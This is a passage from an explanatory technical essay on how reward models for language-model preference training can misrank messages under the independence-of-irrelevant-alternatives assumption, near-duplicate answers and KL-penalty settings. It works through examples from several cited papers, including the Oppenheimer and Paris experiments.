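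If the base policy writes the popular kind less than half the time, F is below 1/2, so any majority exceeds the threshold and the popular kind gets the higher score. That score is too high, because messages of the rarer kind are compared with each other less often.

Longer lists push the threshold further. As N grows, F approaches ζ, so a kind that makes up 80% of the base policy's output needs more than 80% support to get the higher score. The fitted gap then approaches

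r₁ − r₂ = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)).

The first term measures how many people want a kind of message, and the second measures how common that kind already is in the base policy's output. With very long lists, a kind therefore scores high when it is more popular than its share of that output would suggest. The minority's kind can get a high score because the base policy writes too little of it for the people who want it.

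The failure can also appear after a successful round of training. With a base share of 80%, support of 60% and a penalty strength of 1, training on pairs gives an optimal policy that writes the popular kind about 86% of the time. If the developer then uses that policy as the new base policy and collects choices from triples, the threshold is about 62%. Support is still 60%, so the second reward model gives the less popular kind the higher score, though only by about 0.08.

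### How far the policy moves

Even when the less popular kind of message gets the higher score, the policy can still write the more popular kind. Under the objective developers usually optimise, the optimal policy weights each message's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the message's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Larger datasets make the scores more accurate but don't weaken the penalty.

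Take a base policy that writes short answers 80% of the time, so that their odds are 4 to 1, and a reward model that favours detailed answers by ln(4/3). With β = 1, the odds become

4 × exp(−ln(4/3)) = 4 × 3/4 = 3,

so short answers fall only from 80% to 75%. With β = 0.1, the odds become 4 × (3/4)¹⁰, or about 0.23, and short answers fall to about 18%. Detailed answers become the majority of the output once β drops below about 0.21. The correct gap of ln(3/2) in the other direction would raise short answers to 86% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

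These figures assume that the base policy gives short answers 80% of the time, but they use the score gap from triples that always contain two short answers. If the triples were sampled independently from that policy, the two kinds would tie, as in the paper's simulation. But independently sampled sets of four produce a gap of about 0.30, which gives almost the same result, and short answers fall to 75% or 17%.

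The near-certain failure in Proposition 4 depends on a different objective. Xu and colleagues multiply the reward term by |D|, the number of recorded choices, but keep the penalty fixed, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the penalty strength by |D|. With β = 1 and the gap of ln(4/3), five recorded choices would be enough to bring short answers just below half of the output. With 100 choices, the odds of a short answer would be about one in a trillion. The limit theorem therefore applies to a penalty that becomes negligible as data accumulates. It correctly shows which way the scores push the policy, but a developer who uses an average reward and a fixed penalty will get a partial shift.

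Multiplying the reward by |D|, the number of choices, also affects the paper's boundary case, where the true gap is zero. The chance error in the fitted gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√|D|, but after the multiplication it grows in proportion to √|D|, so the push on the policy increases with more data. With a large dataset of triples at the simulation's settings, the policy would produce almost entirely one kind of message, and which kind it produced would depend on chance.

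Standard DPO gives the same result. Fitting the triples makes β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) larger by ln(4/3) for detailed answers than for short ones, so the policy again produces 75% short answers with β = 1 and 18% with β = 0.1.

In the dichotomy model, we can calculate how much such a shift would matter to users. A policy that writes short answers 80% of the time gives a randomly chosen person the kind they want 56% of the time. That figure falls to 55% when 75% of answers are short, and to about 44% when 18% are. Writing only short answers would give 60%, and only detailed answers 40%. The reversal is therefore nearly harmless under a strong penalty, but a weak penalty leads to a worse policy than no preference training.

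With very long lists and β = 1, the base policy's odds cancel the second term of the gap, and the optimal policy writes short answers exactly 60% of the time, matching the share of people who want them. If the developer wants to satisfy as many people as possible with one answer, this is worse than always writing short answers, but a developer who wants variety may prefer it. With β = 0.5, short answers fall to 36%, so the mix no longer matches what people want and can't be justified in this way.

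### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether the reversal occurs with a reward model that reads text. They trained PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, as the reward model on answers to a single prompt about the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, and GPT-4 simulated the human judges. The training data contained 800 queries, each consisting of the prompt and a choice set. The researchers tested the scores on 1,000 pairs and repeated the training with three random seeds.

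The reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of the test pairs. The one trained on sets of four did so in less than 50%, so reversing all its predictions would have made it more accurate. Sampling 1,000 test pairs adds a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points to each accuracy figure, much too small to explain the difference.

The dichotomy model predicts a reversal of this kind. Suppose that 70% of the simulated judges want one kind of answer and that a set of four contains three answers of that kind. Each of the three gets 0.7/3 of the choices, or about 23%, and the remaining answer gets 30%. The fitted scores favour the less popular kind by

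ln(0.3 / (0.7/3)) = ln(9/7) ≈ 0.25.

A reward model trained on pairs from the same judges would score the popular kind higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. On test pairs with one answer of each kind, a model that correctly ranks the popular kind higher would agree with these judges 70% of the time, and one that ranks it lower would agree 30%.

Chance error alone is unlikely to produce this reversal. If all 800 queries included three answers of the popular kind, the standard error of the fitted gap would be about 0.08, roughly a third of the predicted gap, so a dataset of that size would nearly always give the less popular kind the higher score. With a few dozen queries, the reward model would often rank the two kinds correctly by luck, and adding data would then make it worse.

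The paper's explanation of the experiment contains what appears to be a slip. Xu and colleagues remark that IIA would raise a choice probability of 2/5 to 2/3. Suppose that an answer of the less popular kind wins 2/5 of its comparisons with one answer of the popular kind, so that the odds are 2 to 3. If two more answers of the popular kind join the set, the logit formula gives the first answer a probability of

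2 / (2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2/11.

The probability falls, as it must when a logit model gains more options. The figure of 2/3 comes from calculating in the opposite direction, from a set of four to a pair. If an answer gets 2/5 of the choices in a set of four and each of the other three gets 1/5, the logit formula implies that it would win 2/3 of its comparisons with any one of them. This inference causes the reversal, because the same judges would actually choose that answer 2/5 of the time in a pair. The error affects the explanation but not the propositions or the measured accuracies.

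The experiment shows that the reversal can still occur when a reward model has to learn the two kinds of message from text, but it leaves most of RLHF untested. It used only one prompt, so the reward model had to learn only one distinction between answers. A dataset of many prompts would contain different disagreements, with duplicates sometimes on the majority's side and sometimes on the minority's, and the reward model would have to generalise across them. The errors could partly offset one another, or they could accumulate if the base policy consistently favours one popular style.

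No human judged the answers. The designers of a simulated population choose how sharply it is divided, and the calculation with inconsistent judges shows that the reversal depends on how sharp the division is. The researchers also trained no policy on the reversed scores, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a language model's output would change. Xu and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its algebra is easy to check and holds up, but the only evidence that the reversal occurs in practice is one small reward model. The result also applies only to developers who fit the logit model to sets of three or more messages without first converting the sets into pairs.

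## Does training on pairs avoid the error?

Most developers show judges two messages at a time, which avoids the reversal that larger choice sets can cause in the dichotomy model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the flaw "not pronounced" when a developer fits a reward model to pairwise choices and then trains the policy on its scores. But developers often make pairs out of longer lists, and one natural way to do this brings the reversal back. Even when judges compare only two messages at a time, the reward model's scores can rank the wrong message first if there are three or more kinds of message.

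### Turning larger choice sets into pairs

A judge who ranks several answers at once produces many comparisons quickly. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt and trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Developers often convert rankings into pairs, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026).

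Some applications record only the judge's favourite. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer support worker, who sends one or writes a new one. How the worker would have ranked the rest isn't recorded. Xu and colleagues propose converting such choices into pairs, which they say "could offer more robust results", though they warn of other flaws. Whether the conversion helps depends on which pairs the developer keeps.

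The choice sets in the Oppenheimer experiment contained one concise answer and three informative ones, and about 70% of the simulated judges wanted an informative answer. Suppose a developer records the winner of each set as having beaten each of the three losers. The concise answer wins 30% of the time and is then credited with three wins over informative answers, an average of 0.9 per set. An informative answer wins 70% of the time but is then credited with only one win over the concise answer, an average of 0.7 per set. The concise answer therefore scores higher by ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25.

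The logit model gives the same gap when a developer fits it directly to the sets of four. In the converted data, the odds of x against y are P(x | S) / P(y | S), the ratio of their shares in the original set. A developer who treats these as the odds in a straight comparison of x and y is assuming Luce's condition, so the conversion builds IIA into the data before the developer trains any model. The conversion also leaves the threshold F for failure unchanged. If a set contains a messages of the popular kind and b of the other, the popular kind wins pb mixed pairs on average and loses (1 − p)a. Across all the mixed sets, its wins outnumber its losses only if its support p exceeds its average share of those sets, which is F.

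Complete rankings give a different result. The 30% who want a concise answer rank it above all three informative ones, and the 70% who want an informative answer rank it below all three. On average, the concise answer wins 0.9 of its three comparisons per set and the informative answers win the other 2.1, the same 30:70 split as direct comparisons would produce.

| Pairs the developer keeps | Wins for concise, per set | Wins for informative, per set | Higher score |
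|---|---|---|---|
| Winner with each loser | 0.9 | 0.7 | concise, by 0.25 |
| Winner with one random loser | 0.3 | 0.23 | concise, by 0.25 |
| All pairs from a full ranking | 0.9 | 2.1 | informative, by 0.85 |
| Best with worst | 0.3 | 0.7 | informative, by 0.85 |

A full ranking includes the comparisons that a single choice leaves out. When an informative answer wins, the judge also prefers the other two informative answers to the concise one, but recording only the winner omits those preferences. The missing comparisons would all have counted against the concise answer. A developer who can't afford full rankings could ask for only the best and worst answers, which is enough to restore the right order in this example.

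However, pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. In the dichotomy model, a judge prefers either all three informative answers to the concise one or none of them. So 800 rankings contain 2,400 comparisons between the two kinds of answer, but only as much information about the score gap as 800 separate choices. Treating the pairs as independent would make the standard error of the gap too small by a factor of about 1.7.

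### Why scores from pairs follow the average win rate

Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equally frequent pairs match the Borda count's ranking because of the condition for the best fit. Write q(z) for the share of comparisons in which message z appears as the opponent. At the lowest loss, a small change in r(x) must make no difference, and this requires that

Σ q(z) P(x beats z) = Σ q(z) / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(z)))).

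The left side is the average win rate of x in the data, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict. Every message faces the same mix of opponents (a comparison with itself counts as a tie), so the right side is larger for a message with a higher score. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the average win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for judges whose differences are not part of the reward model's input. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are equally frequent and that each message's score can vary freely.

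An average win rate depends on the opponents, and near-duplicates change the opponents. Suppose that a prompt asks for a description of Paris and that the three available answers are about romance, art and food. Romance beats art in 60% of comparisons and food in 55%, and art beats food in 70%. A population of consistent judges can produce these figures:

- 30% rank romance first, then art, then food.
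- 25% rank art first, then romance, then food.
- 15% rank art first, then food, then romance.
- 30% rank food first, then romance, then art.

Romance's average win rate against the other two answers is 57.5%, and art's is 55%. We then add to the dataset a second food answer that judges value exactly as much as the first.

| Answer | Average win rate, one food answer | Average win rate, two food answers |
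|---|---|---|
| Romance | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Art | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Food | 37.5% | 41.7% |

Art moves into first place because it does well against food, and food now counts twice. In the fitted scores, romance goes from about 0.07 ahead of art to about 0.10 behind it. Yet romance still beats every other answer head to head, and no judge's preferences have changed. With a KL penalty strength of 0.1 and a base policy that writes about art and romance equally often, the optimal policy would go from writing about art half as often as romance to writing about art 2.8 times as often as romance.

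This can happen without anyone deliberately adding a copy. If the base policy writes the answers and the developer pairs them at random, art scores higher than romance whenever more than 40% of the answers are about food. Going from one food answer in three to two in four crosses that threshold. The ranking of romance and art therefore depends on how often the base policy writes about a third topic.

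The reversal can happen only with at least three kinds of message. With two, the difference between their average win rates is always the majority's share minus one half, however many copies of each there are. There must also be an opponent against which the less preferred message does better, as art does against food. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition that rules this out. If each judge's departures from the average opinion are independent across messages and follow the same distribution for every message, the scores rank messages by their average value to the judges. Then, of any two messages, the one with the higher average value does at least as well against every opponent, so no mix of opponents can reverse their order.

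### What the assumption contributes when the data are pairs

The reward model in the Paris example always satisfies Luce's condition. In every choice set, it predicts odds for romance against art of about 1.07 to 1 when the data contain one food answer and about 0.90 to 1 when they contain two. Because the extra food answer changes the fitted odds, the fitting procedure again violates Arrow's condition.

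The IIA assumption still contributes to the error through the product rule, which requires odds to multiply across comparisons. The odds of romance against art are 1.5 and those of art against food are about 2.3, so the odds of romance against food should be 3.5. They are actually about 1.2, so no set of three scores can fit all three comparisons, and the fitted scores are a compromise. Adding a food answer gives more weight to the comparisons with food, which changes that compromise. If the odds did multiply, one set of scores would fit every comparison exactly, and adding copies of an answer would not change them. The dichotomy model's odds do multiply when its data are pairs, so it shows no failure there.

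Before fitting, developers sometimes replace the judges' shares with a majority vote, so a 55% preference and a 95% preference produce the same label. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent alignment projects do this. The scores then rank messages by how many rivals each one beats by majority, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, romance beats every rival, so it would stay first with any number of food answers. But a majority vote needs several judges for each pair, and it discards the size of each majority. It also protects less against added copies when majority preferences form a cycle, because copies of one message then add to the tally of whichever message beats it.

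Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that average win rates also give judges a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with two food answers, 30% of judges rank romance first, art second and food third. If slightly more than one in six of them voted for food over art, art's share against food would drop below 65% and romance would regain first place. Those judges would get romance ranked above art by misreporting their preference between art and food.

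Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a practical case of pooled disagreement using HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then had each model score safe answers against harmful ones produced by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The harmful answer scored higher in 52.4% of cases with the model trained on helpfulness data, 3.7% with the one trained on harmlessness data and 25.1% with the one trained on both. The three models predicted which of two ordinary answers people found more helpful with 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% accuracy, respectively.

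The combined model had no information about which criterion a judge had applied, so its scores had to trade one off against the other. Any method that pools two criteria into one score must make such a compromise, so these figures don't isolate the effect of average win rates. The experiment also did not vary the number of near-duplicates. It does show that training a reward model on pairwise choices settles disagreements that the developer may never have noticed.

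### Robustness to near-duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn the problem with copies into a formal requirement. They borrow the idea from voting theory, where a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the winner, except possibly to replace it with its own copy. Their requirement for reward models is stricter, because a policy responds to all the scores, not just the highest.

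Their definition needs a measure of distance between messages. A natural choice is the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts lie close together. They assume that each judge's valuation changes gradually with this distance, so that messages close together have nearly equal value for everyone. An algorithm is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of messages and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever a new message joins the set within ε of an existing one,

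- the new message and the existing one receive scores within δ of each other, and
- no existing message's score changes by more than δ.

The definition applies only to representative data, in which the recorded win rates match those of the whole population. This condition separates the effect of copies from chance error. In a small dataset, adding a copy also adds comparisons, which might reasonably change the scores.

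Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method fails this requirement. The method minimises the usual loss for pairs plus a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(x)², which keeps scores finite even if one message wins every comparison. Their counterexample has three messages and three groups of judges, who choose by the logit formula with the following weights.

| Message | Group 1 (40% of judges) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
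|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Message a beats b in 64% of comparisons, b beats c in 64%, and c beats a in 55%. If a comparison of a message with itself counts as a tie, a has the highest average win rate, 53%, and b has 50%. Adding an exact copy of c raises b to 53% and lowers a to 51%, so b now has the highest score. Every judge satisfies Luce's condition here, but their pooled choices violate the product rule.

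In both examples, adding a message that gives no information about anyone's preferences changes which message the policy will favour. Majority preferences in this population form a cycle, so someone could argue that none of the three messages clearly should rank first. The Paris example with a 60% majority for romance over art is harder to dismiss, because romance beats all its rivals.

A developer can merge an exact copy's data with the original's before training, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Any rule for merging messages needs a cut-off, and two messages that are not quite similar enough to merge will still count separately. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common in generated text, because a language model's answers to one prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles. The number of answers in each cluster then depends on how the developer sampled and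 filtered them as well as on what people want.

### The Paris case study

Procaccia and colleagues tested the failure on text with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and also played the judges. The researchers instructed each simulated judge to really like one topic, be mildly interested in another and be very uninterested in the third. The order was romance, art, food for 40% of the judges; food, romance, art for 30%; and art, food, romance for 30%.

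The researchers built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew the topic of each answer at random from the three topics. For the second, they added restaurants as a fourth topic, so about half of the answers were about food. They turned the answers into embeddings, trained small neural networks to score them, and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

Answers about romance had the highest average score with the original data, but adding the restaurant answers put answers about art first. Average win rates predict this change. If every simulated judge followed its instructions perfectly, romance would win 53% of comparisons in the first dataset, art 50% and food 47%. In the second, art would win 55%, romance 50% and food or restaurants 47.5%. As in the earlier example, art overtakes romance once food accounts for more than 40% of the answers.

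The result shows that the problem can persist when the formula is replaced by a neural network, which has to generalise from one answer to another. Unlike the Oppenheimer experiment, this one used pairs. But its designers chose a population whose majority preferences form a cycle and added a topic that overlaps with an existing one, so a reversal was likely from the start. The added answers were also not strictly near-duplicates, since a description of restaurants may differ a good deal from one of French pastries. The experiment instead changed how much of the dataset concerned food.

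Procaccia and colleagues say that the case study doesn't show how common clones are in practice. They suggest that a model's unprompted descriptions of Paris might cover the three topics more evenly than their prompts did. The size of the effect also depends on the judges, and no human judges took part.

### Weighting messages by how distinctive they are

Procaccia and colleagues propose reducing the influence of messages that have close neighbours. They assign every point in the space S of all possible messages to the nearest message in the dataset, which divides S into a Voronoi diagram. The weight w(x) is the share of S assigned to message x, so messages in crowded regions get less weight than isolated ones.

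In an example from the paper, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three messages are at three of its corners. A fourth message then appears close to one of these three.

| Position of message | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new message takes most of its neighbour's weight, and the other two lose little. The two neighbours have a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. That difference would shrink towards zero if the new message were closer to the corner.

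The weighted method multiplies each comparison in the loss by the weights of both messages:

L(r) = − Σ w(x) w(y) P(x beats y) ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))) ) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the first sum runs over every ordered pair of messages. The resulting scores rank messages by a weighted average win rate, Σ w(y) P(x beats y), in which each opponent counts according to its weight. If the messages are spread evenly, all the weights are equal and the ranking is the same as with the standard method.

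Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. They first show that adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of the other messages. Next, they show that splitting one message's weight between two identical messages doesn't change the scores. Finally, because judges value the near-copy almost as they value the original, replacing an identical copy with a near one changes the win rates only slightly. The proof bounds the change in scores by a multiple of the square root of the distance between the copies. That multiple can be large if λ is small or some message has a tiny weight, so a developer can't tell from the theorem how close two paraphrases must be for their effect to be negligible.

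In the Paris case study, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same when the researchers applied the weights and added the restaurant answers. They estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from a cube in the embedding space. Much of that cube doesn't correspond to any sensible answer, so they repeated the analysis with points closer to the observed answers. Romance again came first in both datasets.

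The weights make scores stable, but they don't make the scores agree with majority preferences. In the earlier example, romance beats art and food head to head. If the three topics occupy equal parts of the space, two food answers share a weight of one third, which is below the 40% at which art overtakes romance. If food occupies half of the space, art scores higher than romance even with a single food answer in the data. The developer determines these proportions by choosing an embedding, a measure of distance and a boundary for the space. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that the guarantee holds only relative to those choices. For example, if an embedding places a polite refusal close to a rude one, the two would be weighted as near-copies even if judges value them very differently.

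The theorem also assumes that judges have compared every pair of messages often enough to reveal the true win rates. But a language model usually writes new messages for each comparison, so each message appears only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar messages and treating each group as one. Each group would then have more comparisons, but two groups could still be near-copies.

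### When messages cannot have independent scores

The average win rate result assumes that the developer can set each message's score independently. A real reward model computes all its scores with one set of parameters, so raising the score of one message also changes others. Suppose a model's score is a constant times the number of words in the answer, and every judge ranks four answers in the order 500, 190, 200 and 50 words. The longer answer wins in five of the six pairs, so the best-fitting constant is positive, and the model scores the 200-word answer above the 190-word one even though every judge prefers the 190-word one.

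Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that Bradley–Terry fitting and broad generalisations of it can violate basic requirements of this kind. They study linear reward models, which multiply each of a message's features by a number and add up the results. They also represent each judge by a direction in the same feature space, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains, so the failure can occur even when a linear score could express every judge's tastes.

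If each message's score could be set independently, a message that everyone prefers to another would always have the higher average win rate and therefore the higher score. The error comes from restricting the scoring function, and it can occur without near-duplicates. Unlike chance error, it doesn't disappear with more data of the same kind. Because developers often train the features along with the final layer, Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case, but they report that later work extends the failure to richer reward models.

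A different fitting method can reduce these errors. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear reward models that violates two requirements less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model, on both synthetic and real preference data. The first is that if everyone prefers one message to another, the preferred message should score higher. The second is that scores should follow the majority's ranking whenever majority preferences form a consistent order. In the Paris example, majorities prefer romance to both art and food, and art to food, so scores that put art above romance break the second requirement, even though each message's score can be set independently.

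## Why can separate scores favour near-duplicate messages?

A policy can become repetitive even when its reward model ranks every message correctly. Suppose again that 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, and that a chatbot shows each person two drafts. Two short drafts satisfy 60% of people, while one draft of each kind satisfies everyone. But if a developer scores each draft separately and adds up the scores, two short drafts get the highest total, because a short draft scores higher than a detailed one.

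Scoring messages separately can favour near-duplicates with or without IIA. IIA does cause repetition in two other cases, when a training method uses the policy's own probabilities as scores and when a developer uses the logit model to choose a set of messages.

### An average score gives no credit for variety

The usual training objective is the policy's average score, Σ π(x) r(x). This is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a policy that mixes two kinds of message gets the weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the score of the higher-scoring kind.

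To see that this has nothing to do with the logit model, let each message's score be the share of people it satisfies, which is 0.6 for a short answer and 0.4 for a detailed one. A policy that writes a short answer with probability q has an average score of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q = 1. That is the right policy for a person who reads only one answer. If the person reads two answers that the policy writes independently, the chance that at least one is of the kind they want is

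0.6(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4(1 − q²) = 0.4 + 1.2q − q².

This is highest at q = 0.6, where the policy satisfies 76% of people. Always writing short answers satisfies only 60%. A policy that could plan its two drafts together would write one of each and satisfy everyone, but an average of separate scores does not reward it for doing so.

People read several messages when a chatbot offers alternative drafts or when they ask it to try again. A list of ideas within one answer is different because it is a single message, so a reward model can score it higher for being varied.

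Separate scoring ranks a near-duplicate and a different message equally if they have the same score, because it doesn't lower a message's score for repeating another. But a near-duplicate of the best message scores almost as high as the best message, whereas a good message of another kind may score noticeably lower. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the five with the highest scores, all five may be versions of one answer.

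### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty can keep some variety in the output. In the formula for the optimal policy, π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, two messages with the same score have the same multiplier, so

π*(x) / π*(y) = π₀(x) / π₀(y).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this ratio does not depend on β. If two messages score the same, changing the strength of the penalty does not change how often the optimal policy writes one relative to the other.

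The same formula gives the total share of a family of paraphrases. If every message in family K has the score r(K), then

π*(K) = π₀(K) exp(r(K)/β) / Z,

where π₀(K) is the family's total share of the base policy's output. The number of paraphrases doesn't appear. If the base policy expresses an idea in 30% of its answers, the optimal policy gives that idea the same total share whether the base policy uses one wording or a thousand. Extra wordings help an idea only if they increase its total share of the base policy's output.

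However, a family that starts with a large share keeps it. Suppose 90% of a base policy's jokes are versions of one pun, the other 10% are different jokes, and all of them score the same. The optimal policy will still tell the pun 90% of the time. The other jokes would reach half of the output only if their scores exceeded the pun's by β ln 9, or about 0.22 when β = 0.1.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this influence of the base policy as a bias. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but a language model favours apples by 90% to 10%. With β = 1, this happens if the base policy already favours apples by about 79% to 21%, because the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's odds by the odds from people's preferences. The scores already match people's preferences exactly, so a more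 accurate reward model would not help.

If each person gets only one suggestion, always suggesting apples would satisfy more people than matching the 70:30 split. Matching makes more sense if the output should represent a range of opinion.

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy practically ignores the minority's preference. To see whether base policies favour some answers strongly enough to cause it, they had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B each generate two answers per prompt, then compared the probabilities within each pair. One answer was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other. They suggest length may be responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to shrink exponentially with length.

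This measurement compares exact wordings, so it may exaggerate how strongly the base policy favours one kind of answer over another. A particular 300-word answer can be many orders of magnitude less likely than a particular ten-word answer even if the base policy writes long answers half the time, because it spreads that half over a huge number of wordings. Measuring how much of the minority's preference survives would require adding up the probabilities of all the answers the minority would accept.

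### Does the standard objective favour a single answer?

Mode collapse is when a policy concentrates on a few outputs and neglects others that are equally good. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring message, even if people prefer it to the alternative by just 51% to 49%, as in an example from Xiao and colleagues. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also attribute the loss of diversity to maximising expected reward.

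A weak penalty has nearly the same effect. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two messages that the base policy writes equally often and whose scores differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, the optimal policy is more than 10⁴³ times as likely to write the higher-scoring message. They conclude that under common settings the optimal policy has a single mode "by construction", so better optimisation or more computing power would not restore the variety.

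They also show how the penalty strength determines which mode wins. In one simulation, a common kind of output has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer kind has a reward of 1, and the natural logarithms of their base probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally likely under the optimal policy when

β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13.

The rarer output is more likely than the common one only when the penalty is weak enough. At β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely, so both kinds appear regularly only when β is fairly close to 0.13 or larger.

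A KL penalty doesn't guarantee that users will see varied outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that, with this penalty, the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every output the base policy can produce, so it can't collapse to a single one. But that probability could be 10⁻⁴³, which is so small that a user would never see the output.

Another proposed explanation is the direction of the KL penalty. The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), is called the reverse KL, and the forward KL swaps the two distributions. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), methods that minimise the reverse KL are prone to mode collapse because it is "mode-seeking". For example, if a curve with one peak is fitted to a distribution with two, minimising the reverse KL puts the curve over one of the two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, however, that this intuition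 comes from restricted families of curves. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so it can match the target under either direction. They think the main problem is that the target itself is narrow, because of the rewards, the base policy and the penalty strength.

Training can also reduce variety on the way to the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised policy that adjusts one parameter per outcome to increase its average reward. Write p(x) for the current probability of x and a(x) for its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average. They derive

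d/dt ln( p(x) / p(y) ) = p(x) a(x) − p(y) a(y).

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, so a common good outcome gains faster than an equally good but rarer one. Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.5, so the products are 0.15 and 0.10. The difference of 0.05 widens the gap between the two good answers, even though people like them equally.

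Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting growth as exponential and say that it doesn't require unequal rewards. Their equation supports a weaker claim when the two good answers have equal rewards, because both good answers' advantages shrink towards zero as the policy stops writing the bad answer. In the example, the ratio of the good answers' probabilities still grows without limit, but eventually only in proportion to the square root of training time. If all three answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

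Real training uses random samples, which makes ties less stable. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that two common reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, eventually settle on a single answer with probability 1 without a KL penalty and with small enough training steps. This holds even when several answers are equally good. The policy reinforces whichever answer it samples, which makes that answer more likely to be sampled again.

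Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid that has four equally rewarded regions. A policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, despite an added bonus for randomness. When they divided each outcome's reward by how often the policy reached it, the policy covered all four regions.

A KL penalty of fixed strength opposes this drift. If training is exact, the policy ends at π*, where equally scored messages keep the same relative proportions as in the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly concludes that, if the base model is already reasonably capable, the penalty preserves some of its diversity but lowers training accuracy somewhat.

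These arguments do not depend on how the scores were obtained. If a developer replaced the logit model with one that allows correlated tastes, or scored mathematical answers with an automatic correctness check, the same objective would still concentrate the policy on high-scoring messages. Repetitive output in a released model is therefore not enough to show that IIA did any harm.

### When the policy's own probabilities are the scores

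Some training methods use the policy's probabilities as scores instead of a separate reward model. For these methods, IIA can cause problems even when judges compare only two messages at a time.

Inclusive learning is meant to produce a policy that reflects the variety of people's preferences. If 60% of people want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, the policy should write them in those proportions. The method uses ln π(x) as the score of message x in the logit model, so the predicted chance that a judge picks x from the choice set S is the policy's probability of writing x divided by its total probability for the messages in S. The loss is

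L(π) = − Σ ln( π(x) / Σ π(y) ) + β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the outer sum runs over the recorded choices, x is the message that the judge picked, and the inner sum runs over the messages y in that choice set.

In the dichotomy model, 60% of judges pick the short answer from any pair with one short and one detailed answer. With plenty of data, the loss is lowest when each short answer is 1.5 times as likely as each detailed one. Xu and colleagues assume that the policy spreads its probability evenly over the messages of each kind. If there are 10 short answers and n detailed ones, and π(short) is the total probability of the short ones, then

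(π(short)/10) / ((1 − π(short))/n) = 3/2,

which gives

π(short) = 15 / (15 + n).

With 10 detailed answers, the policy writes short answers 60% of the time, as intended. With 100 it writes them 13% of the time, and with 1,000 only 1.5%. People's preferences are the same in all three cases, but detailed answers, the less popular kind, come to make up most of the output because there are more ways to write them.

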